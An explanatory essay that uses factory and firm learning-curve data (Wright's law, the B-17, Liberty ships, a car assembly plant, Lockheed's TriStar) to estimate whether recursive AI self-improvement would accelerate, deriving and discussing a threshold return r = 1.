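# What organizational learning curves show about the returns to reinvesting cognitive effort

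## What does it mean to reinvest cognitive effort, and when do the returns compound?

Reinvesting cognitive effort means using it to get better at cognitive work. A company does this when its engineers write software that speeds up their own engineering. An AI system would do it by helping to design its successor. Each improvement frees up more effort for the next one, but the next one may also be harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Factories, companies and laboratories have recorded their own improvement for decades, and those records are the nearest thing to a measurement of the returns.

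### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all the machines that came after them. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

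Good's premises don't support the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, which designs one that is 2.5% better, and so on forever. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good required, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good doesn't specify how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, or how long that takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name two ways his conclusion could fail. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the process may have to wait for something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as computing power or data.

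### Yudkowsky's restatement

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to develop better algorithms or obtain more computing power.

The illustration in that paper is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team brought to a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction could sustain itself only if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, was at least one. Fermi's pile ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had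 produced the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of compounding therefore depends on both the size of the return and the delay before it can be reinvested.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In the "fizzle", each equal gain in performance on most problems takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement soon stops. In the "combustion", AI joins a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and growth speeds up gradually. In the "explosion", which Yudkowsky thought most likely, an AI system improves its own software so quickly that no one else can keep up. One argument for the explosion was that, in human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Another was that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture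 or science to build themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent.

### Why look at organizations?

Some of Yudkowsky's evidence came from organizations. Intel, the chipmaker, had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each new generation of processors, but computing power doubled in less time than the investment did. The returns for science as a whole looked far worse. The number of scientists had multiplied, but real progress seemed to Yudkowsky about as fast as before. A startup of ten people often seemed as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. These were impressions, and Yudkowsky conceded that the sociology of science was "not really my field". Economists and management researchers have been measuring much the same things since the middle of the last century.

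Organizations are worth studying because they have left better records than any other systems that put thought into improving their own performance. An aircraft manufacturer records how many planes it has built and how many labor hours each one took. A research company records its headcount, its budget and what its products could do each year.

These records can't contain a complete loop. A firm that becomes more productive can hire more engineers and buy them better tools, but it can't give them faster brains, and most of its products can't do an engineer's work. Its history therefore shows how much improvement a certain amount of effort produced. It is much weaker evidence of how much new effort that improvement would have supplied if the product had itself been a researcher. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about how far one should extrapolate from the human record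 to the complete loop.

### The number r

The part of the loop that the records cover can be summarized by a single number. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Here the input is research effort and the output is capability, or efficiency at some task. If doubling cumulative effort doubles capability, r is 1. If it quadruples capability, r is 2, and if it raises capability by only 41%, r is 0.5.

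Effort counts cumulatively because technology builds on all the work done on it so far. Doubling a laboratory's staff therefore does not immediately double its technology.

When effort and capability both grow steadily, researchers often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of capability by the growth rate of effort, a ratio that Cunningham and colleagues call the return to R&D. If an industry's research effort grows by 10% a year and its products improve by 5% a year, r is about 0.5. These products improve at a steady exponential rate because somebody outside the process keeps adding researchers, and progress would slow if the additions stopped. A long run of steady progress is therefore no evidence that r is as high as one.

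### Where the threshold comes from

Write A for capability and R for cumulative research effort, in units that make both equal to one at the start. The definition of r then becomes

A = R^r

For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 4 when r is 0.5 and about 1.41 when r is 2.

Now close the loop. AI systems do the research, and the amount of research they get through each month is proportional to their capability. Compare any doubling of A with the one before it. It takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort, since R started from a level higher by that factor. But the effort also arrives twice as fast, since the systems doing the work are twice as capable. Dividing one by the other gives

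time for this doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r = 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below one, and less time if r is above one. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings |
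| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain. With r at 2, the infinitely many doublings that remain all fit into the next few weeks, because the doubling times in years, 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 and so on, add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4. In theory, capability becomes infinite at 3.4 years.

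Capability keeps growing at any positive value of r, but its growth rate rises only when r is above one. At r = 1, growth is exponential. The threshold in the nuclear pile is different, because k = 1 separates exponential growth from decline. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of one.

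A calculation that Yudkowsky used to make about computer chips shows how much depends on the research effort each doubling requires. Chip speeds had been doubling every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on the chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9 and the one after that 4.5, and chip speed would become infinite at 36 months. The formula above approaches this halving only as r grows without limit. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same number of researcher-years, although Intel's research effort had been climbing. Yudkowsky did not defend the figures, and claimed only that research should go substantially faster once researchers can reinvest its results in their own speed.

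### What the threshold assumes

The derivation assumed that research effort is proportional to capability, but it may not be. A system that scores twice as high on some measure of capability may be only slightly more useful in the laboratory, because people still have to choose the experiments. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive therefore uses the return to research, r, multiplied by how strongly research effort responds to better AI, which itself depends on several steps. If doubling capability produced only half a doubling of effective effort, r would have to exceed two before progress accelerated.

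The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers working at once get through twice as much research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drop that assumption by adding a second number, p, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the labor working in parallel doubles. It falls below one when researchers duplicate each other's work or have to share a fixed supply of computers. The ratio between successive doubling times becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Their median value for p is 0.3, which is partly a guess, since they know of no good evidence on how much parallel researchers hinder each other. With p at 0.3 and r at 2, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and the date of the infinity moves from 3.4 years to about ten. The threshold stays at r = 1, so p affects how sharply progress speeds up or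 slows down but not which of the two happens.

### When r changes along the way

The formula reaches infinity because it holds r constant forever, so it isn't a forecast for any real quantity. Davidson and colleagues give the growth of the human population as a case of real acceleration. The population was about 200 million at the start of the common era and took about 1,100 years to double. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. Anyone who extended that series in 1960 would have predicted an infinite population within a lifetime or so, but population growth has slowed since then. Davidson and colleagues describe accelerating growth as always being one stretch of an S-shaped curve that later flattens.

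Davidson and Houlden build this into their model by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, until r reaches zero at some ultimate limit. If r starts at 2 and falls by 0.2 per doubling, with p at 1 for simplicity, the first doubling again takes a year. Later doublings get shorter until r reaches 1, when they take about three and a half months, and then they get longer. The tenth and last takes more than a year and a half, and all ten take six years.

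Growth no longer becomes infinite, but it still produces a thousandfold gain in six years. An r above one today is therefore weak evidence of how far progress will eventually go, and even if r is bound to fall below one someday, there could be a very large jump before then. For any particular technology, we would want to know both the current value of r and how quickly it declines.

Three kinds of evidence from organizations bear on these numbers. Factory records show how a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, with total units produced as a proxy for cumulative effort. Economists of innovation compare progress in an industry or field with its number of researchers, sometimes over many decades, to see whether each researcher achieves less over time. Studies of research teams and companies of different sizes show how output changes as an organization adds people, which bears more on p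 than on r.

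## How fast do firms improve as they gain experience?

In 1936 T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of an airplane's cost against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the graphs looked like straight lines, which means that each doubling of the number built lowered the cost by the same percentage. Wright had little data. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of the series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40.

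Thompson (2012) writes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that the idea had already been prominent in military procurement for at least a decade. Psychologists already used the term "learning curve" for individuals, but Wright was careful not to apply it to his result. Whether experience causes the savings is a separate question from how fast they arrive.

### Wright's law

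The usual formula is

cost of unit N = cost of unit 1 × N^(−b)

where b is the learning exponent. Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), which is the progress ratio. Aircraft planners often assumed a ratio of 80%, for which b is about 0.32. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* also calls this the "Minus One-third Curve", after the approximate exponent. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours of labor, an 80% curve looks like this:

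| Unit | Labor hours | Productivity, relative to unit 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 800 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 640 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 512 | 1.95 |
| 16 | 410 | 2.44 |
| 32 | 328 | 3.05 |
| 64 | 262 | 3.81 |
| 128 | 210 | 4.77 |
| 1,024 | 107 | 9.31 |

Productivity first doubles at around unit 9. It doubles again at around unit 74, and a third time at around unit 640.

The law has two versions, which people sometimes mix up. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the cost guide of the US Government Accountability Office, associates Wright with the version in which the average cost of all units so far falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of output. Suppose the first ten units cost $100 each on average and the curve is a 90% one. The first twenty then average $90, so the second ten must have cost only $80 each. On an 80% cumulative-average curve, the second unit would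 take 600 hours rather than 800. The difference matters a good deal when pricing a small order. After the first dozen units or so, though, each unit's cost falls by nearly the same percentage per doubling in both versions, so b means much the same thing in either.

### How much the rate varies

The formula also fits many products besides airplanes. Mishina lists shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors, and the National Academies' *Manufacturing Systems* (1992) calls it valid for a wide variety of products in many industries. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, went further and called the learning curve a natural characteristic of organized activity, like the bell curve for the sizes of tomatoes. He thought companies outside the aircraft industry were losing money by planning as if their costs would stay level.

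The slope of the learning curve varies much more than its shape. In a review in *Science*, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple (1990) reported that large productivity gains are typical but that some organizations show little or no learning. The best-known collection of slopes comes from Dutton and Thomas (1984), who drew on more than 200 empirical and theoretical studies and plotted 108 progress ratios. The most common value was 81 or 82%, close to the aircraft planners' rule. The ratios ranged from 55%, where costs fall by 45% with each doubling of output (b = 0.86), to 108%, where costs rise by 8%.

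Boeing's B-17 bomber was a fast learner by these standards. The five planes that its Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each, leaving out engines and armament. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. The conventional regression, as Mishina reports it, gives a b of 0.472 and a progress ratio of about 72%. (Mishina considers the estimate biased, for reasons that bear on what drove the savings.)

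Organizations doing the same work also learn at different speeds. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) describes sixteen hospitals that adopted the same minimally invasive heart surgery and improved at significantly different rates. The two that researchers studied closely differed in how stable their surgical teams were, whether the teams met to review operations afterward, and how the surgeons coached. Among 27 regions of the Royal Dutch Mail Company, those with more spare capacity and more temporary employees learned faster. Firms may also struggle to repeat their own successes. A tire cord maker ran one production line as a learning laboratory, and its improvement projects helped the firm reduce waste faster, but similar laboratories in its other plants fell short of expectations.

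Lapré concludes that managers are responsible for the learning rate and shouldn't treat it as given. This counts against Hirschmann's comparison with the bell curve, at least for the slope. It also means that a well-run organization could exceed the typical b of 0.3. The measured ratios may overstate how fast firms in general improve, since a process that never got cheaper was less likely to stay in production long enough for anyone to study it.

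### Steady improvement needs growing output

Each doubling of experience takes twice as many units as the last, so a plant that makes the same number of units every year improves more and more slowly. On an 80% curve, the labor needed per unit falls by 20% during the second year, 12% during the third, 3.3% during the tenth, and 1.6% during the twentieth.

A plant's output has to grow exponentially for the plant to keep improving by the same percentage every year. If output has been growing by 10% a year for a long time, cumulative output also grows by 10% a year, and productivity on an 80% curve grows by about 3.1%. Boeing cut the labor needed per plane by nine-tenths in less than three years, but its monthly deliveries rose from 5 planes to a peak of 362 over that time. At five planes a month, a plant would have needed more than a century to build the 6,847 B-17s of the production version.

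An industry with a long record of falling costs may therefore have a quite ordinary learning exponent and a fast-growing market.

### What if a firm reinvests every gain?

Firms do have one feedback loop available to them. Suppose that a firm keeps the same workers and machines and uses every gain in productivity to make more units, all of which it can sell. Doubling its productivity then doubles the number of units it makes each month, and so doubles the rate at which it gains experience. Write A for productivity and E for cumulative output, in suitable units:

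growth of E per month = A, and A = E^b

These are the equations for AI systems that do their own research, with b in place of r, so each doubling of productivity takes 2^(1/b − 1) times as long as the one before. The threshold, b = 1, corresponds to a progress ratio of 50%. The comparison is an original calculation, not a published result, although economists have long used the same equations in growth models.

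| Progress ratio | b | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (aircraft planners' rule) | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| 72% (B-17) | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 55% (lowest in Dutton and Thomas) | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45% | 1.15 | 0.91 |

If a firm on an 80% curve reinvests every gain and takes a year to double its productivity, the second doubling takes a little over four years, the third about 18 and the fourth about 80. Its productivity rises in proportion to time raised to the power 0.47, compared with 0.32 at constant output. In the long run, reinvestment makes the firm's percentage rate of improvement about one and a half times what it would be at constant output, but that rate still falls toward zero.

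None of the 108 progress ratios in Dutton and Thomas's collection is below 50%, so learning from production alone, with inputs fixed, wouldn't have produced accelerating growth in any of these cases. The lowest ratio comes fairly close, with each doubling of cumulative output taking only 12% longer than the last, but the typical firm's ratio is much higher.

Real firms don't hold their inputs fixed, of course. They hire people and buy machines, often out of the profits that higher productivity brings. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, gives the formula for this case. If inputs grow at a rate n, productivity growth settles at

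b × n ÷ (1 − b)

With a b of 0.32 and inputs growing by 10% a year, productivity grows steadily by about 4.7% a year, but only as long as the inputs keep growing. *Perspectives on Learning by Doing and Learning by Investing* (Groth, 2016) gives a similar condition for a whole economy. If the exponent is below one, sustained growth per person requires a growing labor force, but if it is exactly one, a constant labor force is enough.

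The calculation also counts each unit produced as one unit of learning effort. That is questionable when a plant doubles its output without adding engineers, because the number of people who might think of a better way to build the planes stays the same. And it assumes that the firm keeps the same process, and the same b, forever.

### Does learning on one process run out?

Under a power law, the time needed to build each unit keeps falling toward zero, so a plant on an 80% curve that ran long enough could build a bomber in an hour. Young finds this implausible and suggests that people can learn only a finite amount from using any one process. For millennia, for example, Europeans harnessed their horses with a strap that pressed on the throat and choked them. Their experience with it never led them to the far better trace harness, which Avar invaders brought to Europe in the sixth century.

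Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, show how such a limit could arise. In their model, someone doing a task has to choose a setting, such as the speed of a production line, before knowing what would be best that day. The best setting varies from day to day around an average that the person doesn't know. Efficiency at the task is

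A × [1 − (y − z)²]

where z is the chosen setting, y is the one that would have been best, and A is the efficiency of a perfect choice. After each production run the person sees what y was, updates the estimate of the average by Bayes' rule, and uses the new estimate as the next setting.

Call the initial uncertainty about the average u and the day-to-day variation v, both measured as variances. After n runs, the remaining uncertainty x is

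x = uv ÷ (v + nu)

which shrinks toward zero. If the job consists of k tasks, and a mistake in any one of them reduces the value of all the others, expected efficiency is

A × (1 − x − v)^k

As x shrinks to zero, efficiency approaches its maximum of A × (1 − v)^k. Mistakes still happen at that point, but more experience doesn't help to avoid them because they come from unpredictable day-to-day variation.

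For example, if u is 0.2 and v is 0.1, a job with one task starts at 78% of its ceiling and reaches 93% after one run. A job with ten such tasks starts at 8% and reaches 46% after one run, 78% after four and 95% after twenty. The ten-task job takes longer to learn, but it can improve about twelvefold, compared with less than a third for the one-task job. Jovanovic and Nyarko found the same tendencies across the learning curves they examined.

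With enough tasks, the model also produces an early period when each run brings a larger improvement than the one before, because correcting one mistake makes it more valuable to correct the rest. During this period, the learning exponent would be above one. Jovanovic and Nyarko say this is rarely seen in practice. After this period, the exponent falls steadily toward zero, and a power law describes only the early part of the curve.

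They fitted the model to twelve data sets, some of which do level off. At one Western Electric plant in 1977, the output of newly hired workers rose by 10.8% between their first and second months, then by 2.0%, 0.8%, 0.4% and zero in the following months. A power law matched to the 10.8% gain, assuming steady output, would still predict a gain of 2 or 3% in the last month. However, these were individuals learning an existing routine job, so the ceiling they reached wasn't necessarily the plant's.

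Other cases are less regular. Surgeons learning to widen blocked heart arteries succeeded in 56% of their first two operations and were still improving after a hundred, when their success rate passed 70%. The basic model leveled off far too early to fit their results, so Jovanovic and Nyarko had to add a second, fifty-task component. Productivity on a new steel-finishing process rose from 34% of its eventual level to 76% in nine months, then did not improve for most of a year. It was only 64% in month 20 but jumped to 96% the next month. An observer in the plant's second year could have mistaken the plateau for the limit of improvement.

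The model is flexible enough that a good fit isn't strong evidence for it. It fits data from students landing simulated planes almost equally well with six tasks or with 77. Where the fitted curves miss the data, they tend to rise too quickly at first and flatten too soon, which suggests that real learning tapers off more gradually than the model implies.

Longer industrial records also contain plateaus. *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (Asher, 1956) examined whether airframe costs follow a straight line on logarithmic scales. Young reports that Asher and several others of that period argued that learning is bounded, but that none of them tested this formally. In 1991, Epple, Argote and Devadas reported a significant slowdown, and Head found that experience had no detectable effect in the last 25 of 50 years of data on British steel rails. At constant output, experience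 would double only once in those last 25 years, so an effect of ordinary size could be hard to detect.

Young argues against unbounded learning using the example of China, where technology largely stagnated for about 600 years after the Sung dynasty while the population grew enormously. The formula for growing inputs predicts steady progress under those conditions. But a whole economy is a loose test of a factory equation, since wars and politics can also hold back technology. The evidence points in a fairly clear direction for the threshold: if b declines as a process matures, the slowdown is worse than the 4.3-fold lengthening on an 80% curve.

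### Moving to a new process

Firms can start again on something else, and they constantly do. In a published comment on Jovanovic and Nyarko, the economist Zvi Griliches argued that any one learning activity eventually has diminishing returns, but people who have learned one thing shift to another, so returns need not diminish overall if new technologies keep arriving. Groth likewise describes new products as starting on a new learning curve, with a lot to learn at the beginning and some of the old knowledge carried over.

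A firm that switches to a new process may be less productive for a time than it was at the end of its old learning curve. Young points out that James Watt's steam engine of 1765 was mainly useful for pumping water out of mines. It became a general source of power only after better-bored cylinders arrived in 1776 and a gearing system for rotary motion in 1781. Even in 1869, waterwheels and turbines supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing.

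In Young's model, which is based on this history, each new good starts out inferior to mature ones and improves with production experience, up to a limit. Continued learning therefore requires new inventions, which are profitable only if learning keeps up. Nobody invents when markets are small or invention is expensive. If markets are very large or invention is cheap, invention outpaces producers' learning, and the economy grows only as fast as that learning allows. Subsidizing invention then has no effect on long-run growth.

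## What causes the improvement, and do organizations keep it?

A learning curve is a correlation between cost and cumulative output. A firm gains by reinvesting its savings in more production only if making the extra units is what lowers the cost. Thompson calls the correlation one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there is too little direct evidence that it reflects organizational learning. Businesses acted on the correlation anyway, and the Boston Consulting Group built its practice around an "experience curve", on which costs fall by 20 to 30% every time output doubles, without limit.

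Wright offered three explanations for his graphs, and in Thompson's view only one of them is unambiguously learning. The other two fit equally well with ordinary economies of scale, which depend on how much a plant makes each month, not on how much it has made before. For example, a plant with a bigger order can spread the work of setting up a machine over more planes. Mishina points out that Wright's reasons match, almost one for one, those Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the efficiency of a pin factory.

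### Why experience is hard to isolate

As a growing firm's cumulative output rises, the firm also buys machines, makes more per month, and picks up ideas from other industries. If output grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative output is close to a straight line over time, so a regression can't separate the effect of experience from that of anything else that improves steadily. Causation can also run backward, since a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will sell more, and the firm will accumulate experience faster.

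Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out the problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose that costs fall at a rate a for reasons unrelated to experience, and that experience lowers them further with a true learning exponent b. Demand would grow at a rate d if prices stayed the same, and it rises by another ε percent for each 1% fall in price. If prices equal costs and output grows steadily, a regression of cost on cumulative output gives

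measured b = (a + bd) ÷ (aε + d)

which equals the true b if a is zero. Now take a product with no learning at all, so that b is zero. Its costs fall by 3% a year because of progress elsewhere, demand grows by 6% a year on its own, and ε is 1. Output then grows by 9% a year and the measured b is 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. That is almost exactly the aircraft planners' 80% curve, in a factory where nobody has learned anything. Thompson obtained spurious learning curves of this kind in simulations.

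If the true b is 0.32, the regression overstates learning when demand rises by less than about 3% for each 1% cut in price. This error can make the returns to experience look closer to the threshold of one than they are.

### Evidence from wartime production

The Second World War makes it easier to separate these causes. Battlefield needs, much more than price, determined what American factories made. Orders also soared and then collapsed, so output did not rise steadily over time.

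The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers. The labor needed for each ship fell steeply, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning from experience. Thompson reexamined the case in 2001 with better records of the yards' equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that labor productivity had improved mostly because the yards had more capital, and that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning. Some of the apparent gain also came from building lower-quality ships. A yard can't repeat the gain from new equipment by building more ships with the equipment it already has.

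Lafond and colleagues assembled a much broader set of wartime records. It included 152 series of monthly labor hours, mostly for aircraft, early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and price indices for the contracts of several War Department branches. They estimated b with and without a steady time trend. The trend represents everything that lowered costs regardless of how many units of the product a factory had made.

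| Data | b, experience only | b, with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor hours | 0.25 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the trend contributed about equally. With the trend included, the progress ratios are 86%, 96% and 93%, which all give flatter curves than the typical 80%. If a firm on the 86% curve (b = 0.22) reinvested every gain, each doubling of its productivity would take about 12 times as long as the one before, compared with 4.3 times on an 80% curve.

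The result for labor hours is the firmest, since it hardly changes when each product has its own time trend. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears with these separate trends, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the original size. It is also unclear what the trend consists of. In the labor data it is 2.2% a month, far faster than technology generally advances, so it probably includes the wartime build-up of machinery. "Experience" also combines several things, because it stands for anything that grows with a product's output. Lafond and colleagues found no monthly figures for research on each product, so they could not separate the effect of research from that of practice.

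### How Boeing built the B-17 with a tenth of the labor

Mishina investigated why the labor needed for each B-17 fell by nine-tenths at Boeing's Seattle plant. New machinery does not explain most of the drop. Boeing had made 69% of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1941 and 96% by the end of 1942, and it did not invest further in productive capacity for the last two versions of the plane. The plant was designed to make 75 planes a month but eventually made 362. The plane did not become simpler to build either, since most design changes added guns and other equipment.

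The workers did not become more skilled either. The number of production workers peaked at 21,083 in February 1942 and then stayed around 17,000. Many experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with anyone it could find. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. When the plant reached peak efficiency, most of the people building the planes had worked in a factory for only a year or two.

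The organization of the work did improve. The average time a plane spent in the building fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. Assembly took about 80% of the labor, and much of that went into reworking parts that didn't fit. Boeing reduced the rework with templates, illustrated instructions and better procedures for developing tools. It also divided the plane into more and more subassemblies so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way, which required very close coordination. The production planning and control staff grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the later figure includes people working on the B-29. Mishina concludes that these managers were the ones who learned, and that what they learned went into the production system.

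Mishina also tested a different measure of experience, the plant's highest monthly output to date. The idea is that a plant learns when it has to do something new rather than when it repeats familiar work. With cumulative output as the only variable in the regression, its learning exponent is 0.47. Controlling for current monthly output and capital per hour of labor lowers the exponent to 0.29, and also adding record monthly output lowers it to about 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

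That evidence is not decisive, because almost every month set a new record while production was expanding, so record output and current output were nearly the same. They differed clearly only in the last several months of data, when production was falling. Labor per plane rose by about 40% in the last four of those months, but Boeing was also converting the plant to the B-29 then. The pattern also isn't general. Ford's production of an armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, yet the labor needed for each one kept falling. Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's result does not hold across their data.

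The evidence against practice by individual workers is stronger, since it doesn't depend on the regression. The workforce kept changing and the savings continued.

### Research behind the curve

If managers and engineers produce the savings, a learning curve partly reflects deliberate problem-solving. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen examined this in 2000, using detailed learning curves for individual products at a chemicals producer. As Lafond and colleagues summarize the study, costs followed production experience most closely for products on which the company had carried out specific projects to improve the manufacturing process. Sinclair and colleagues argue that production affects how much a firm can expect to gain from research. Saving one cent per kilogram is worth more on a product that sells in large quantities, so a firm will assign its chemists to those products, and output and cost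 savings will go together even if nobody learns anything from repetition.

Research does not always lower costs, however. In *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of “learning by doing”*, Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew compared prices with cumulative output for Indian manufacturers between 1988 and 2012. They used prices because multi-product firms don't report the cost of each product, and among single-product firms price and cost moved together almost exactly. A doubling of cumulative output went with a price fall of 23% for washing machines and 11% for passenger cars, but a rise of 35% for generators.

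Dosi and colleagues examined four broad groups of industries. In all four, firms that spent more on research tended to have curves that fell less or even rose. Heavier investment in equipment went with steeper falls in three of the four. Dosi and colleagues suspect that the research went into better products, which also cost more to make, but they had no direct measure of quality. If they are right, a curve based on cost or price can make successful research look like negative learning.

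All this changes how a learning exponent bears on r, the return to research effort. Suppose that research produces all of a factory's savings, and that cumulative research effort goes through g doublings each time cumulative output doubles. Then

b = r × g, so r = b ÷ g

If research effort doubles as often as output does, r equals b. If it doubles only half as often, a typical b of 0.32 corresponds to an r of 0.64, and if it doubles about a third as often, r is one. In a firm whose research effort grows faster than its output, r is lower than b. Most factory records don't include research effort, so we can't infer from a b well below one that r is also below one. The result that reinvesting gains in production doesn't produce acceleration still holds, because it depends on b.

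### A car plant that had to start over

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses unusually good data for separating learning from investment. The data cover about 190,000 cars built in one production year at a large automaker's assembly plant, with records of several hundred operations on each car. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organized the workers into teams, and the machinery then stayed essentially the same all year.

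The researchers measured defects instead of cost because the speed of the line depended largely on demand. Cars averaged about 70 defects when production started in mid-August, about 20 eight weeks later, and about 10 by the end of the year. The learning exponent was about 0.3, which means defects per car fell 19% with each doubling of cumulative output. Adding a time trend did not reduce the exponent, unlike in the wartime results. Fixed machinery may partly explain the difference.

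Even here, the improvement did not come automatically from repetition. Inspectors examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day and graded each fault by its seriousness. The most serious faults, such as headlights that didn't come on, declined fastest, and trivial ones, such as a slightly uneven gap beside the hood, declined slowest. Levitt and colleagues think this suggests the plant directed its effort toward the faults that mattered most. They also suggest that cumulative output may only accompany the real cause of the improvement. A firm with a new product has good reason to spend much of its time solving problems at first and then shift toward production, which would make defects fall as output rises.

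The plant illustrates the formula for r if we suppose that a fixed team of engineers was responsible for the whole improvement. Over the first eight weeks, cumulative output rose about a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, while defects halved 1.8 times, so b was about 0.27. Between the end of the first week and the end of the eighth, the team's cumulative effort rose eightfold, or three doublings, which makes r about 0.6. But if the team had already spent eight weeks preparing the line, its cumulative effort rose only from 9 weeks to 16, and r is about 2.2. The same record can therefore give an r below or above one, depending on how much earlier work we count. Neither value describes a process that could reinforce itself, because halving the defects in a car doesn't double anyone's ability to find more of them.

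### Where the knowledge sits

The company started a second shift seven weeks after the first. Its workers had only watched the first shift at their stations for a week, but they did slightly better than the first shift from the outset and averaged 5 to 10% fewer defects over the year. If only the first-shift workers had held the knowledge, the second shift should have begun with something like the original 70 defects per car. First-shift defects were about 15% higher than expected while the second shift was getting started, perhaps because the plant had moved people or attention to the new shift.

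Other details suggest the same thing. A fifth of the stations accounted for more than 80% of the defects, and stations that had many defects during the day tended to have many at night, when different people worked at them. Levitt and colleagues estimate that keeping absences fairly low all year would have reduced defects by only about 1%. They conclude that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and organization. This fits with the B-17 plant, where productivity rose while the workforce turned over.

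The knowledge carried over less easily to new products. In December the plant began making a second version of the car, built on the same platform. It started with far more defects than the first version had by then, though fewer than the first version had started with, and took four weeks to catch up. A third version, introduced in March, never caught up. It averaged about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with 8 for the other two. During its introduction, defects in the first version, the one most similar to it, rose by almost 30%. Levitt and colleagues suggest that solving the third version's problems took resources away from the first.

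A new group could therefore take over a working process almost at once, but the same people lost much of their advantage when the product changed.

### Lockheed's lost experience

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStars, a wide-body airliner, between 1970 and 1984. For the first 112 planes, labor per plane followed a steep learning curve, falling by 30% with each doubling of output. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours began to rise. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, explains the reversal by supposing that the company lost part of its experience every month:

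experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

An ordinary learning curve sets δ to 1, so a plane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month. Benkard estimates that the monthly δ at Lockheed was 0.96, which leaves 61% of the original experience after a year (0.96¹²). Adding δ to the model cut its squared errors by more than three-quarters.

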